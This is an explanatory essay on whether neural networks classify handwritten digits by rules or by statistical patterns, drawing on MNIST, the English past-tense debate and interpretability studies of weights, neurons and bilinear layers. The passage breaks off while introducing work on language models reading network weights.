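# Do neural networks recognise by rules or by patterns? The evidence from handwritten digits

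## What it means to recognise a digit by a rule or by a pattern

Handwritten digit recognition is the task of labelling an image of a handwritten digit with the correct number, from 0 to 9. It was one of the early practical uses of artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, and it is still the usual first exercise for students of machine learning. A network trained on labelled examples can name new digits almost without error, but we can't tell from a label how the network reached it.

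A network that recognises handwritten digits may have learned something like a rule, such as that an 8 is two closed loops, one above the other. Or it may add up many weak statistical patterns in the pixels, none of which a person would recognise as part of an 8. Both methods give the same answer on nearly every tidy digit but can give different answers on an odd one, so which method the network uses matters to anyone deciding how far to trust it.

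Programmers turned to machine learning because the rules for recognising digits are hard to write down. A 9 is naturally described as a loop at the top with a vertical stroke at the lower right, but Michael Nielsen warns in his textbook chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* that trying to make such a description exact leads to "a morass of exceptions and caveats and special cases". Some people leave the loop open, and others curl the stroke. A network might still find a rule that people cannot easily write down, but the difficulty suggests that there may be no short rule covering every legible 9.

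### The images and the network

Most experiments use MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in the early 1990s from a larger collection belonging to NIST, the US standards agency. The details of the exact procedure were later lost, but *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs most of them. MNIST's creators scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed its centre of gravity at the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. Each of the frame's 784 pixels has a brightness from 0 to 255, so a network receives an image as a list of 784 numbers.

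A feedforward network passes those numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The small one in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson on a mathematics education site, has 784 inputs, two middle ("hidden") layers of 16 neurons each, and ten outputs, one per digit. A neuron here is just a unit that holds a number. To get that number, the program multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function. For a neuron in the first hidden layer:

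a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The x's are the pixels, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The function σ is a curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. Without such a curve, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The network's answer is the digit with the largest of the ten outputs.

All the knowledge in this network is stored in 13,002 weights and biases, which typically start out random. For each training image, a cost function measures how far the ten outputs are from the ideal, commonly 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the cost, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the cost. After many such steps, the network labels about 96% of new images correctly, and 3Blue1Brown gives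 99.75% for more modern designs. Nobody programs the network to look for loops or strokes, and its first-layer weights look like loose blobs.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a network computes and uses, whether or not a person could name it. The simplest features come from a *template*, a grid with one weight per pixel. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results measures how well an image matches the template. Every neuron in the first hidden layer starts with this calculation, since it has 784 weights, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. Later layers combine features, usually in a *distributed representation*, where many neurons together represent each feature and each neuron helps represent many features. A network can therefore represent the upper loop of an 8 without having a single neuron for it.

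### A ring on a five-by-five grid

A *rule* is a procedure based on abstract properties of the input, such as the number of closed loops, that gives the same answer whatever else about the input changes. *Pattern-based recognition* adds up how closely the input matches many regularities found in the training data. A toy example small enough to check by hand shows how the two differ.

A ring of 8 inked pixels around the blank centre of a 5 by 5 grid makes a crude 0. A template for this 0 gives +1 to those 8 pixels and −1 to the other 17, and an image's score is the sum of the template's values at the image's inked pixels. The competing rule counts holes. A hole is a blank region that has no path to the edge of the grid by steps up, down, left or right through blank pixels.

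| Image | Template score | Holes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in the centre | 8 | 1 |
| Same ring, one pixel to the right | 0 | 1 |
| Centred ring, middle pixel of one side missing | 7 | 0 |
| Centred ring plus a stray dot in a corner of the grid | 7 | 1 |
| Larger ring along the edge of the grid | −16 | 1 |
| Blank grid | 0 | 0 |

When the ring moves one pixel, four of its pixels land on +1 and four on −1, so its score is zero, the same as for a blank grid. The ring still has its hole, so the rule's answer stays the same. Removing one pixel from the ring barely changes the score but opens the hole, which changes the rule's answer.

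Neither method is better in every case. A skipping pen or a scanner that loses pixels can leave a tiny gap in a 0, which a person still reads as a 0. The template recognises this image too, but the hole-counter misses it because the ring is no longer closed. The hole-counter does better when the ring is closed but shifted sideways, since the template no longer matches it.

Rules and templates are two ends of a range. A 3 by 3 ring fits in nine places on the grid, so one could build nine templates, one for each place, and take the highest score. The combined detector would work wherever the ring sits, as a rule does, but it would still tolerate a gap and miss the larger ring, as a single template does. A network with hidden layers can combine templates in this way, and the same network could handle common shapes almost by rule while storing unusual ones as special cases.

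### The dispute over the English past tense

Before MNIST existed, psychologists and linguists argued about the same distinction, using the past tense of English verbs as their test case. Children learning English often say *came* at first, then *comed*, then *came* again, and they readily turn an invented verb such as *rick* into *ricked*. Many linguists took this as proof that children learn a rule of adding *-ed*.

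In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that behaved in much the same way with no rule written into it. It had 460 input units for the sound of the verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a fragment of sound in context, and a weighted connection ran from every input to every output. An output unit summed the weights from the active inputs, and the higher the total, the more likely it was to switch on. When an output unit was wrong, training adjusted the weights leading into it by one step to reduce the error.

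Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular. The many new regular verbs immediately caused the network to start regularising irregular ones, but it recovered over the remaining rounds of training. On 86 verbs that were not in its training, it got more than 90% of the sound features right, and its answers included *wept* and *clung*. Rumelhart and McClelland compared language to a honeycomb. A rule describes the honeycomb's regular shape, but the forces that press the wax into hexagons contain no statement of that rule.

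A miniature network in the same chapter shows how this can happen. It has eight inputs and eight outputs and can store at most eight unrelated pairs. Yet it learned 18 pairs that all followed one regularity (copy two of the three active units, swap unit 7 for unit 8 or the reverse), because what it learned from one pair helped with the others. When one of the 18 pairs broke this regularity, the network at first applied the regularity to it anyway. After 500 passes through the set, it nearly always got the exception right too, using the same weights.

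Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 in *On Language and Connectionism*. Of the 86 new verbs, 72 were regular, and they counted 24 failures among those. For six, including *jump* and *soak*, no answer rose above the noise. For others the network produced bizarre forms, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail* and *toureder* for *tour*. The count is a little harsh, since the correct form was also among the network's strong candidates for 12 of the 24, and Rumelhart and McClelland could point out that young children in a classic experiment regularised invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince attributed the failures to the network's lack of a variable standing for "any stem". It had only responses to particular sounds, so a verb whose sounds were poorly represented in training could leave it with no basis for an answer, whereas the rule "add *-ed* to the stem" applies to any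 stem.

They argued that people memorise irregular verbs, which cluster in families by resemblance (*sting*, *sling*, *string*), and apply a rule only to regular ones. If so, a new verb's resemblance to known verbs should affect how readily people give it an irregular past tense, but not how readily they add *-ed*. *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns*, a later study from Pinker's side of the debate, found this. People were happy with *splung* for the invented verb *spling* and less so with *nust* for *nist*, but they added *-ed* to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as readily as to the ordinary-sounding *plip*. The 1986 network's regular endings, by contrast, varied strongly with how familiar a verb sounded. This is good evidence against that network as a model of adult speakers, but it does not show whether a network with hidden layers and more data would have the same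 fault.

Researchers have since taken up the same question with language models. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave the open model GPT-J invented adjectives to turn into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They compared its choices with those of a program that learns rules and one that chooses by similarity to stored words. For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, the two programs did equally well, matching 89% of GPT-J's choices for *-able* and over 99% for *-ish*. They differed only where English is irregular. For adjectives in *-ous*, the best similarity program matched 70% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule program 66%, and the gap was even smaller for *-ive*. These margins are modest, and there is contrary evidence from other models and tasks. *Is analogy enough to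 draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) tested new phrases such as *counterfeit scarf* and found that an analogy program did worse than the best language model, and that its successes and failures correlated poorly with the model's.

### Rules and similarity in the psychology of categories

Outside language, psychologists distinguish generalising by rule from generalising by similarity. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment in which people learned which foods caused an allergy. The examples followed a hidden rule: foods had the opposite effect in combination from the one they had alone. After studying the same examples, people made different predictions about a new pair of foods that had each caused an allergy alone. Some went by resemblance and predicted an allergy, while others had noticed the rule and predicted that the pair was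 safe.

Researchers still dispute whether the mind has separate mechanisms for applying rules and for judging similarity. Some treat a rule as similarity with attention fixed on one property. In line with this view, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, place the two on a continuum, from rules that use as few features as the task allows to comparisons with stored examples that use many or all. On a simple task with points in a plane, their small neural network fell between a linear classifier, which behaved as if it used a rule, and a method based on closeness to known examples. They found no general reason to prefer either end of the continuum, since similarity fails on combinations of features absent from the training data, and a rule can misclassify rare cases that are genuine exceptions.

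A network can learn a regularity and memorise exceptions to it at the same time. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed learners whose training labels mostly followed one hidden regularity, while the rest were random and had to be memorised. Learners with enough spare parameters could do both with the same weights. However, a "rule" in their model is the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a template on the definitions above, so the result does not show a network computing something like "two closed loops".

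### Three marks of a rule

If a network does use a rule, an experimenter should be able to see signs of it.

One sign of a rule is that the behaviour extends beyond the range of the training examples. Counting holes, for example, works for a ring of any size, including sizes absent from training. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people sorted lines by length and steepness, then saw lines well outside the range they had practised on. People carried the boundary between the categories over to the new lines only when it was easy to put into words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that standard networks fail in a similar way on inputs that their training did not cover.

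Another mark of a rule is that irrelevant changes do not affect the answer. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the rule. Moving a digit or thickening its strokes a little does not change the number of loops, but turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so a sound rule for digits must take orientation into account. The verb *ploamph* was a test of this mark, because someone who adds *-ed* by rule should add it whatever the stem sounds like.

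A rule can also be stated more briefly than a list of the cases it covers. Farné and colleagues give the example of addition, where learning the procedure is better than storing every sum. A list of sums for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, while the procedure taught in school fits in a few lines. A short description written by someone who has studied a network would show that it has learned something similarly brief, if the description correctly predicts the network's answers on new inputs, including its mistakes. Counting the weights would not show this, because the small digit network has 13,002 of them whatever it has learned.

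Each mark is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own to tell a rule from a pattern. For example, the nine-template detector ignores position, as a rule would, but it is still made of templates.

### Why a test on images from the same source shows none of them

Machine learning researchers call test data *in-distribution* when it comes from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different one, as when a model is trained on scans from one hospital and tested on scans from another. MNIST's test set is in-distribution by design. NIST originally supplied training digits written by Census Bureau employees and test digits written by 500 high-school students, whose digits were substantially harder to recognise. According to Yadav and Bottou, the makers of MNIST put digits from both groups into both the training and test sets to remove this mismatch.

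A high score on such a test shows that the network has done more than memorise its training images, because the test images are new. The score also predicts performance on more digits of the same kind. When Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 lost test digits, a network with an error rate of 0.82% on the official test images had an error rate of 1.08% on the reconstructed ones.

A high test score does not establish any of the three marks of a rule. The test digits occupy the same 20 by 20 box as the training digits, so none lies outside the training range of size or place, and the test hardly varies the things that a rule ought to ignore. Yet the score can depend closely on those things. A rounding error left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test, even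 though a half-pixel shift does not change how many loops an 8 has. The score does not measure brevity either, because it counts only right answers, whether a short procedure or a thousand templates produced them.

If two classifiers each misclassify at most 1% of the images from some source, they can disagree on at most 2% of those images, because they agree wherever both are right. There is no such limit on how much they disagree on images from elsewhere. There are a great many of these, since a 28 by 28 frame with 256 levels of brightness allows about 10^1888 different images.

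The same problem arises when we already know that the learner uses a rule and only want to know which one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that learn to put past-tense sentences into the present, where the verb must be singular or plural. They could make the verb agree with the subject, which is correct English, or with the nearest noun before it. In the training sentences, and in the test sentences from the same source, these two nouns always match in number, so both rules give the right verb and a perfect score is consistent with either. The rules give different verbs only when one noun is singular and the other plural.

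## What the weights and neurons of trained digit classifiers show

A test score does not show how a network reaches its answers. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and record every neuron's output on any image. Interpreting these numbers is harder, and researchers have tried several methods on digit classifiers.

### Blobs instead of edges

The small network with 13,002 weights and biases comes from a series of lessons by Grant Sanderson, the founder of 3Blue1Brown. The first lesson, *But what is a Neural Network?*, describes what one might hope the network's two hidden layers do. Each neuron in the first layer would respond to a short edge in a particular place in the image. Neurons in the second would combine edges into loops and long lines, so that one of them would switch on for almost any loop near the top. The output layer would then only have to learn which parts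 make up which digit, such as a loop above a loop for an 8, and the network would come close to using a rule.

Weights for the first step are easy to write by hand. A detector for a short horizontal edge has positive weights on the pixels along the edge, negative weights on the pixels just above and below, and zeros everywhere else. Without the negative weights, it would respond just as strongly to a large blob of ink covering the same spot. The bias sets how good the match has to be. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum must pass 10 before the neuron is more on than off.

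Sanderson drew the 784 weights of each neuron in the first hidden layer as a 28 by 28 picture, with blue for positive and red for negative. The pictures show loose blobs that look almost random, and no edges. The network reaches 96% accuracy without edge-shaped weights, and 3Blue1Brown reports that changes to the hidden layers can raise this to about 98%.

Sanderson then gave the network an image of random noise, and it labelled the noise a 5 as confidently as it would a real 5. He attributes this to the training. Every training image was a clear, centred digit, and the cost function always rewarded full confidence, so nothing trained the network to give uncertain answers. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that the network detects edges and loops. A network with good edge detectors might also fail on noise, since random speckle could activate many of them at once.

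A stronger reason for doubt is Sanderson's remark that nothing in the training uses the fact that some pixels are next to each other. If someone shuffled the pixels of every MNIST training and test image in the same way, the network would, on average, learn the shuffled digits as well as the originals, because each neuron has a separate weight for every pixel and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. A person would see no strokes or loops in the shuffled images. So nothing in this design favours loops over any other arrangement of 784 numbers that separates the labels equally well. Convolutional networks, which have largely replaced this design for images, apply the same small template at every place in the image, so their results do depend on which pixels are neighbours.

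### What a picture of weights leaves out

A weight picture shows exactly how much each pixel raises or lowers a neuron's total. It does not show what later layers do with the result, so it can make a network look more muddled than it is. Let h be a template for a horizontal stroke and v a template for a vertical one. If one neuron has the weights h + v and another has h − v, each picture is a jumble of both strokes. But a neuron in the next layer that adds the two gets (h + v) + (h − v) = 2h, which is the horizontal stroke alone, and one that subtracts them gets 2v. The curve σ bends these sums a little, but it is nearly straight in the middle of its range, so the strokes still separate approximately. Blobs in the first layer therefore do not prove that the network as a whole ignores strokes.

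Some of what the pictures show was not learned. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. If a pixel is blank in every training image, its weight keeps its random starting value unless the training also shrinks all weights. MNIST digits have blank margins, so speckle in the corners of a weight picture is probably left over from these starting values.

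People can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods of explaining networks give plausible results even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper advises testing any explanation against a specific alternative. For weight pictures, the obvious alternative is a set of pictures from an untrained network.

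How readable the weights are also depends on how the network was trained. Usually, the last layer scores each digit by a weighted sum, and once the network labels every training image correctly, training can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the weighted sum with the distance between a class's weights and the activity reaching the last layer. The loss is then lowest when that distance is zero, so the weights settle at the centre of the class. In a toy problem with five points in a plane, each its own class, the weights ended up on the points themselves. A muddled picture of the weights may therefore be due as much to the loss function as to how the network tells digits apart.

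*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) tests the usual assumption that a high neuron output means some feature is present. Oursland trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer, then altered the hidden values. Multiplying them by anything from 0.1 to 2 left accuracy unchanged at about 98%, as did capping each neuron at half its maximum, but adding a constant of more than about 3% of a neuron's range made accuracy fall quickly. Oursland concludes that the networks measure how far an image is from a learned boundary, and that a small value may carry more meaning than a large one.

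The multiplication result is weaker evidence than the capping result, because multiplying every hidden value by the same number also multiplies all ten weighted sums in the output layer, so the largest stays the largest unless the biases change the order. The capping result suggests that the network's output depends on whether a neuron is clearly active, but not on how active it is. This matters because the most common way to study a neuron is to look at the images that give it its highest values.

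### Neurons and random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied that method to a convolutional network trained on MNIST, searching the test set for the images that most strongly activated individual neurons in one of the upper layers. One neuron's top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a rounded stroke at the bottom. Another neuron's were nearly all 2s. On this evidence, the neurons look like the stroke detectors Sanderson had hoped for.

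Szegedy and colleagues then did the same with random directions. For each one, they picked a random number for every neuron in the layer, multiplied each neuron's activation by its number and added up the results. The numbers didn't come from training, so there was no reason for the total to represent anything. Yet the images with the highest totals also shared strokes. For one random direction, these images were almost all 5s, and for another they were 3s and 2s with a rounded stroke at the upper right. They got the same result on AlexNet, a larger network trained on photographs. They concluded that the information is in the layer's activity as a whole and that single neurons have no special status.

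This is what a distributed representation would look like. In the example of the two muddled neurons, their sum stands for a horizontal stroke, though neither neuron does on its own. An observer could find the stroke only by trying different combinations of neurons.

The experiment shows that a stroke shared by a neuron's top images is poor evidence that the neuron detects that stroke. Similar images produce similar activity in the network, so the top images for almost any smoothly varying quantity will resemble each other. The researchers also wrote their descriptions after seeing the images, and some are loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one neuron. Neurons might still do better than random directions on a stricter test. Szegedy and colleagues say that this kind of inspection does not explain what a network does on the rest of its inputs. The same paper introduced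 adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network mislabels them.

Later work on MNIST found that whether single neurons respond to recognisable digits depends on the size of the layer. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two convolutional networks, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy on the test set. Instead of searching through real images, Gilboa and Gur-Ari computed artificial ones that excite a given neuron as much as possible. Many of these images resembled digits in the narrow network, but not in the wide one. For the wide network, they then averaged the activity over groups of images that the network treated alike, and computed an image for each average. These images were clear and showed finer distinctions than the narrow network made: 4s with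 a closed triangle at the top, 2s with a loop, and 7s with a bar across the stem.

None of these distinctions is needed to name the digit. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also found information that naming the digit does not require, in networks trained on digits shifted sideways by varying amounts. In the wide network, the hidden activity for each digit formed a ring, and an image's place on the ring showed how far the digit had been shifted. A rule for recognising digits should give the same answer wherever the digit is. A network can do this even if its hidden layer encodes position, so finding position there does not show that the answer depends on it.

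### The new case for reading single neurons

For some years, most interpretability researchers believed that single neurons were close to unreadable. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued against this view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind it preliminary, and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function.

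In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a far stricter test than finding a likeness among ten images, because the description has to predict which passages activate the neuron. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse an account of a language model's workings as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the first one's activity into cleaner features.

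*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies examined which inputs excite it. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word *John* more likely. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. Coding can therefore be distributed and still be readable neuron by neuron, a possibility that the 2013 argument did not address.

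Some critics have questioned how much these findings show. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but more neurons overall, and the largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, a larger model has more of them to read. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that what one learns about neurons depends on the inputs used to study them. This applies to digit classifiers too, since a neuron that picks out rounded lower strokes in MNIST images may respond to something else in images that are not digits.

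Little of this transfers directly to digit classifiers. The closest evidence is Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, a network for classifying photographs, whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After some ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks were coarser but did not mix unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had one for each kind. If the same holds for digit classifiers, a layer of 16 neurons that has to separate ten digits should have very coarse neurons, which is consistent with the blobs.

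In contrast, Gilboa and Gur-Ari found that neurons became harder to interpret as the layer grew. The two findings may be compatible. A layer of 2,048 neurons is far larger than ten digits require, so training may have done little to make each neuron specialise. The artificial images may also have made the neurons seem harder to interpret than they are. Shone and Dunlap's question could help to settle this, and it is easy to study in a digit classifier because each neuron in the last hidden layer has only ten outgoing weights, one per digit. But even if every neuron had one clear role, that would not mean the network uses rules, because a neuron that only matches a curve at the bottom of the frame is still a template.

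### A classifier made to be read

In an ordinary network, the curve σ makes it hard to follow the calculation from pixels to answer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a type of layer that does without it. Each hidden neuron in a *bilinear* layer has two templates, w and v. It matches the image x against both and multiplies the results:

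hidden value = (w·x)(v·x)

Here w·x is the usual weighted sum of the pixels. If the rows of a table W hold the first templates and the rows of V the second, the layer is (Wx)(Vx), multiplied entry by entry. This multiplication replaces σ in keeping the network from reducing to a single weighted sum.

The score for a digit, say 5, is a weighted sum of these hidden values. Multiplying out the brackets turns it into a sum over pairs of pixels, in which each pair contributes the product of its two brightnesses times some coefficient. These coefficients form a square table Q, the *interaction matrix* for that digit:

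score = Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

A positive Qᵢⱼ means that ink at pixels i and j together counts towards a 5, and a negative one means that it counts against. For 784 pixels, the table has 614,656 entries, too many to read one by one. (The published network first converts the pixels to a shorter list of numbers by weighted sums. This changes nothing here, because that step can be folded into the templates.)

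Because the pair i, j is the same as the pair j, i, one can make the table symmetric without changing any score. A standard theorem of linear algebra then allows a much simpler description. A symmetric table has a set of special directions, its *eigenvectors*, which it only stretches or flips, and the amount of stretching is the *eigenvalue*, λ. Written in terms of its eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, the score becomes

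score = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a template that can be drawn as a picture. To score an image for a digit, the network squares the image's match with each template, multiplies it by that template's eigenvalue, and adds up the results. A template gives evidence for the digit if its eigenvalue is positive and against it if negative.

As an example, suppose an image has two pixels, and a hidden neuron's first template uses only the left pixel and its second only the right. The score is then x₁x₂, which is 1 if both pixels have ink and 0 otherwise. The table Q has ½ in its two off-diagonal places and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, which weights the pixels equally and has eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, which gives them opposite weights and has eigenvalue −½. The score is therefore ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

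| Ink | Evidence for: ¼(x₁ + x₂)² | Evidence against: −¼(x₁ − x₂)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Right only | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Both pixels | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first template responds to any ink, and the second cancels that response if the ink is on one side only. Together they detect ink in both pixels at once, which neither does alone.

Because of the squaring, if the template with opposite weights had a positive eigenvalue, it would respond to ink on the left or right alone, but not to ink on both sides or neither. An eigenvector can therefore represent two different patterns, one in its positive region and one in its negative region, which cancel when they appear together.

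### What the eigenvectors of a digit classifier look like

For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors found by Pearce and colleagues match the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two match the lower part of the digit. The negative ones match things a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke would be. The leading negative eigenvector for the digit 4 matches a part that would most likely turn a 4 into a 9. However, *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), reports that many eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 look like the entire digit rather than just part of it.

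Networks of the same size learn similar patterns each time they are trained. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained networks of each size several times and compared the leading eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for templates that are identical apart from overall strength and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network. Most of the eigenvectors have little effect on accuracy. Keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and in the workshop paper, keeping ten per digit reduced it by less than 1%.

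The pictures also showed that, in networks trained without added noise, some leading eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the edge of the frame, where few digits have any ink. The networks probably used ink there to classify a few unusual training images correctly. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and left templates that looked more like digits. Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since noise raised it only from 98.05% to 98.34% in the workshop paper. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues confirmed that the edge weights mattered by making a mask by hand that altered only those rarely inked pixels, which was enough to cause errors.

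Reading one eigenvector on its own can mislead, because only the total across all the eigenvectors has a fixed meaning and decides the answer. In the workshop paper, the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to 4s. The network still tells the digits apart, probably because a negative eigenvector for horizontal lines across the middle cancels this response. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 combines strokes with two different slants, one in its positive region and one in its negative region.

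### Are stroke detectors parts of a rule?

The eigenvectors for the 5 come closer than anything else in this work to the parts that Sanderson hoped for. Someone describing a 5 might well mention a flat stroke at the top and a curve at the bottom, and add that the upper right must not curve round. One could read the network's positive templates as the conditions of such a rule and its negative templates as the exceptions.

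But the network adds up the matches, so a strong match in one place can make up for a missing part elsewhere. A rule that required both a top stroke and a bottom curve would reject an image with no top stroke, however good its curve was. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues examined two digits whose classification depended on weighing partial matches. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive templates for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network classified it correctly only because the negative templates counted less against 5 than against the other two. A 2 with a flat top and a steep stem matched the leading template for 7 better than the templates for 2, and the network classified it as a 7.

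The templates are also tied to positions in the image. When Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained a network on digits shifted by up to seven pixels, it learned several eigenvectors for the same pattern at different positions, rather than one stroke detector that worked everywhere. Training on real digits therefore produced the same kind of solution as the nine templates on the five-by-five grid, and there is no reason to expect it to work for shifts larger than those in the training data.

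The full description is also long. Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits, with 784 weights each, come to 78,400 numbers, about six times as many as in Sanderson's whole network. A description in words, such as "flat stroke at the top, curve at the bottom", is much shorter, but the accuracy figures are for the templates, not the words. Showing that the network had learned something brief would require building a classifier from the words alone and checking that it made the same mistakes as the network.

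Under the definitions used here, the network recognises digits by patterns. Its templates are better than raw pixels because many of them match parts that people can name. They could be used to build a rule, but they aren't a rule by themselves.

This conclusion should not be applied to all digit classifiers, because the design of a single bilinear layer partly guarantees it. Every term in the score depends on at most two pixels, while whether a loop is closed depends on its whole boundary. In the smallest case, a single blank pixel is a hole only if all four of its neighbours have ink, and no sum of terms for pairs of pixels equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The score can rise as more of the boundary fills in, and a suitable threshold could even detect when one particular loop closes, but that would be a template for a loop of one size in one place. A network with more layers could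 in principle compute something closer to counting loops, but the extra layers would also make its weights harder to read.

The workshop paper studied a two-layer network, in which each digit typically had one important positive component and one important negative component. For a 6, the positive component responded to sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative one to vague shapes that resembled a 6. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject poor imitations of a 6, which trigger the negative component but not the positive one that would outweigh it. If they are right, the second layer checks how closely an image matches a digit, which is different from counting loops.

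### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Nobody knows the correct description of what a network trained on ordinary digits has learned, so an interpretation can't be checked against a known answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper set a public challenge that had a known answer. He trained a network to sort MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, and invited others to work out the rule from the network. An image was labelled *true* if it was very similar to one particular image of a 1, or to that image's negative (with light and dark exchanged), regardless of which digit it showed.

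Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original challenge with a combination of methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint about what to look for. Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce, Dooms and colleagues could not apply their method to it and instead trained a bilinear network on the same task. The interaction matrix for the difference between the *true* and *false* scores had one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector, shown as a picture, was the secret image of the 1. The same eigenvector also covered the negative of that image, because the match is squared, so a strong match counts whether it falls on the positive or the negative region.

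Two small eigenvectors remained. They seemed to fit quirks of the training data, and they disappeared when training included more noise or similar measures. Unlike most of the digit networks, this network needed biases, because it had to compare the similarity with a cut-off point.

This is the best evidence that the pictures can be trusted, because there was a definite answer and the method found it without using the training data. But the case was favourable, because one squared template measures almost exactly the similarity to an image or its negative, so the network could express the secret rule in a single term. The rule was also a rule only in that Casper had written it down, since comparing an input with a stored image is template matching. A harder test would use a label that depends on something like the number of loops. A network with one bilinear layer would have to approximate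 that label with many templates, and its eigenvectors might show the approximation without revealing what it approximates.

### A language model reads the weights

In 2026 researchers began asking whether general-purpose language models could interpret a network's weights themselves. One report described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working out what small networks do from their weights, and writing the weights of new ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, could do the first of these. Ahmed trained small convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters on five sets of images and gave Claude every weight as plain text. The prompts did not name the dataset or its classes, and Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

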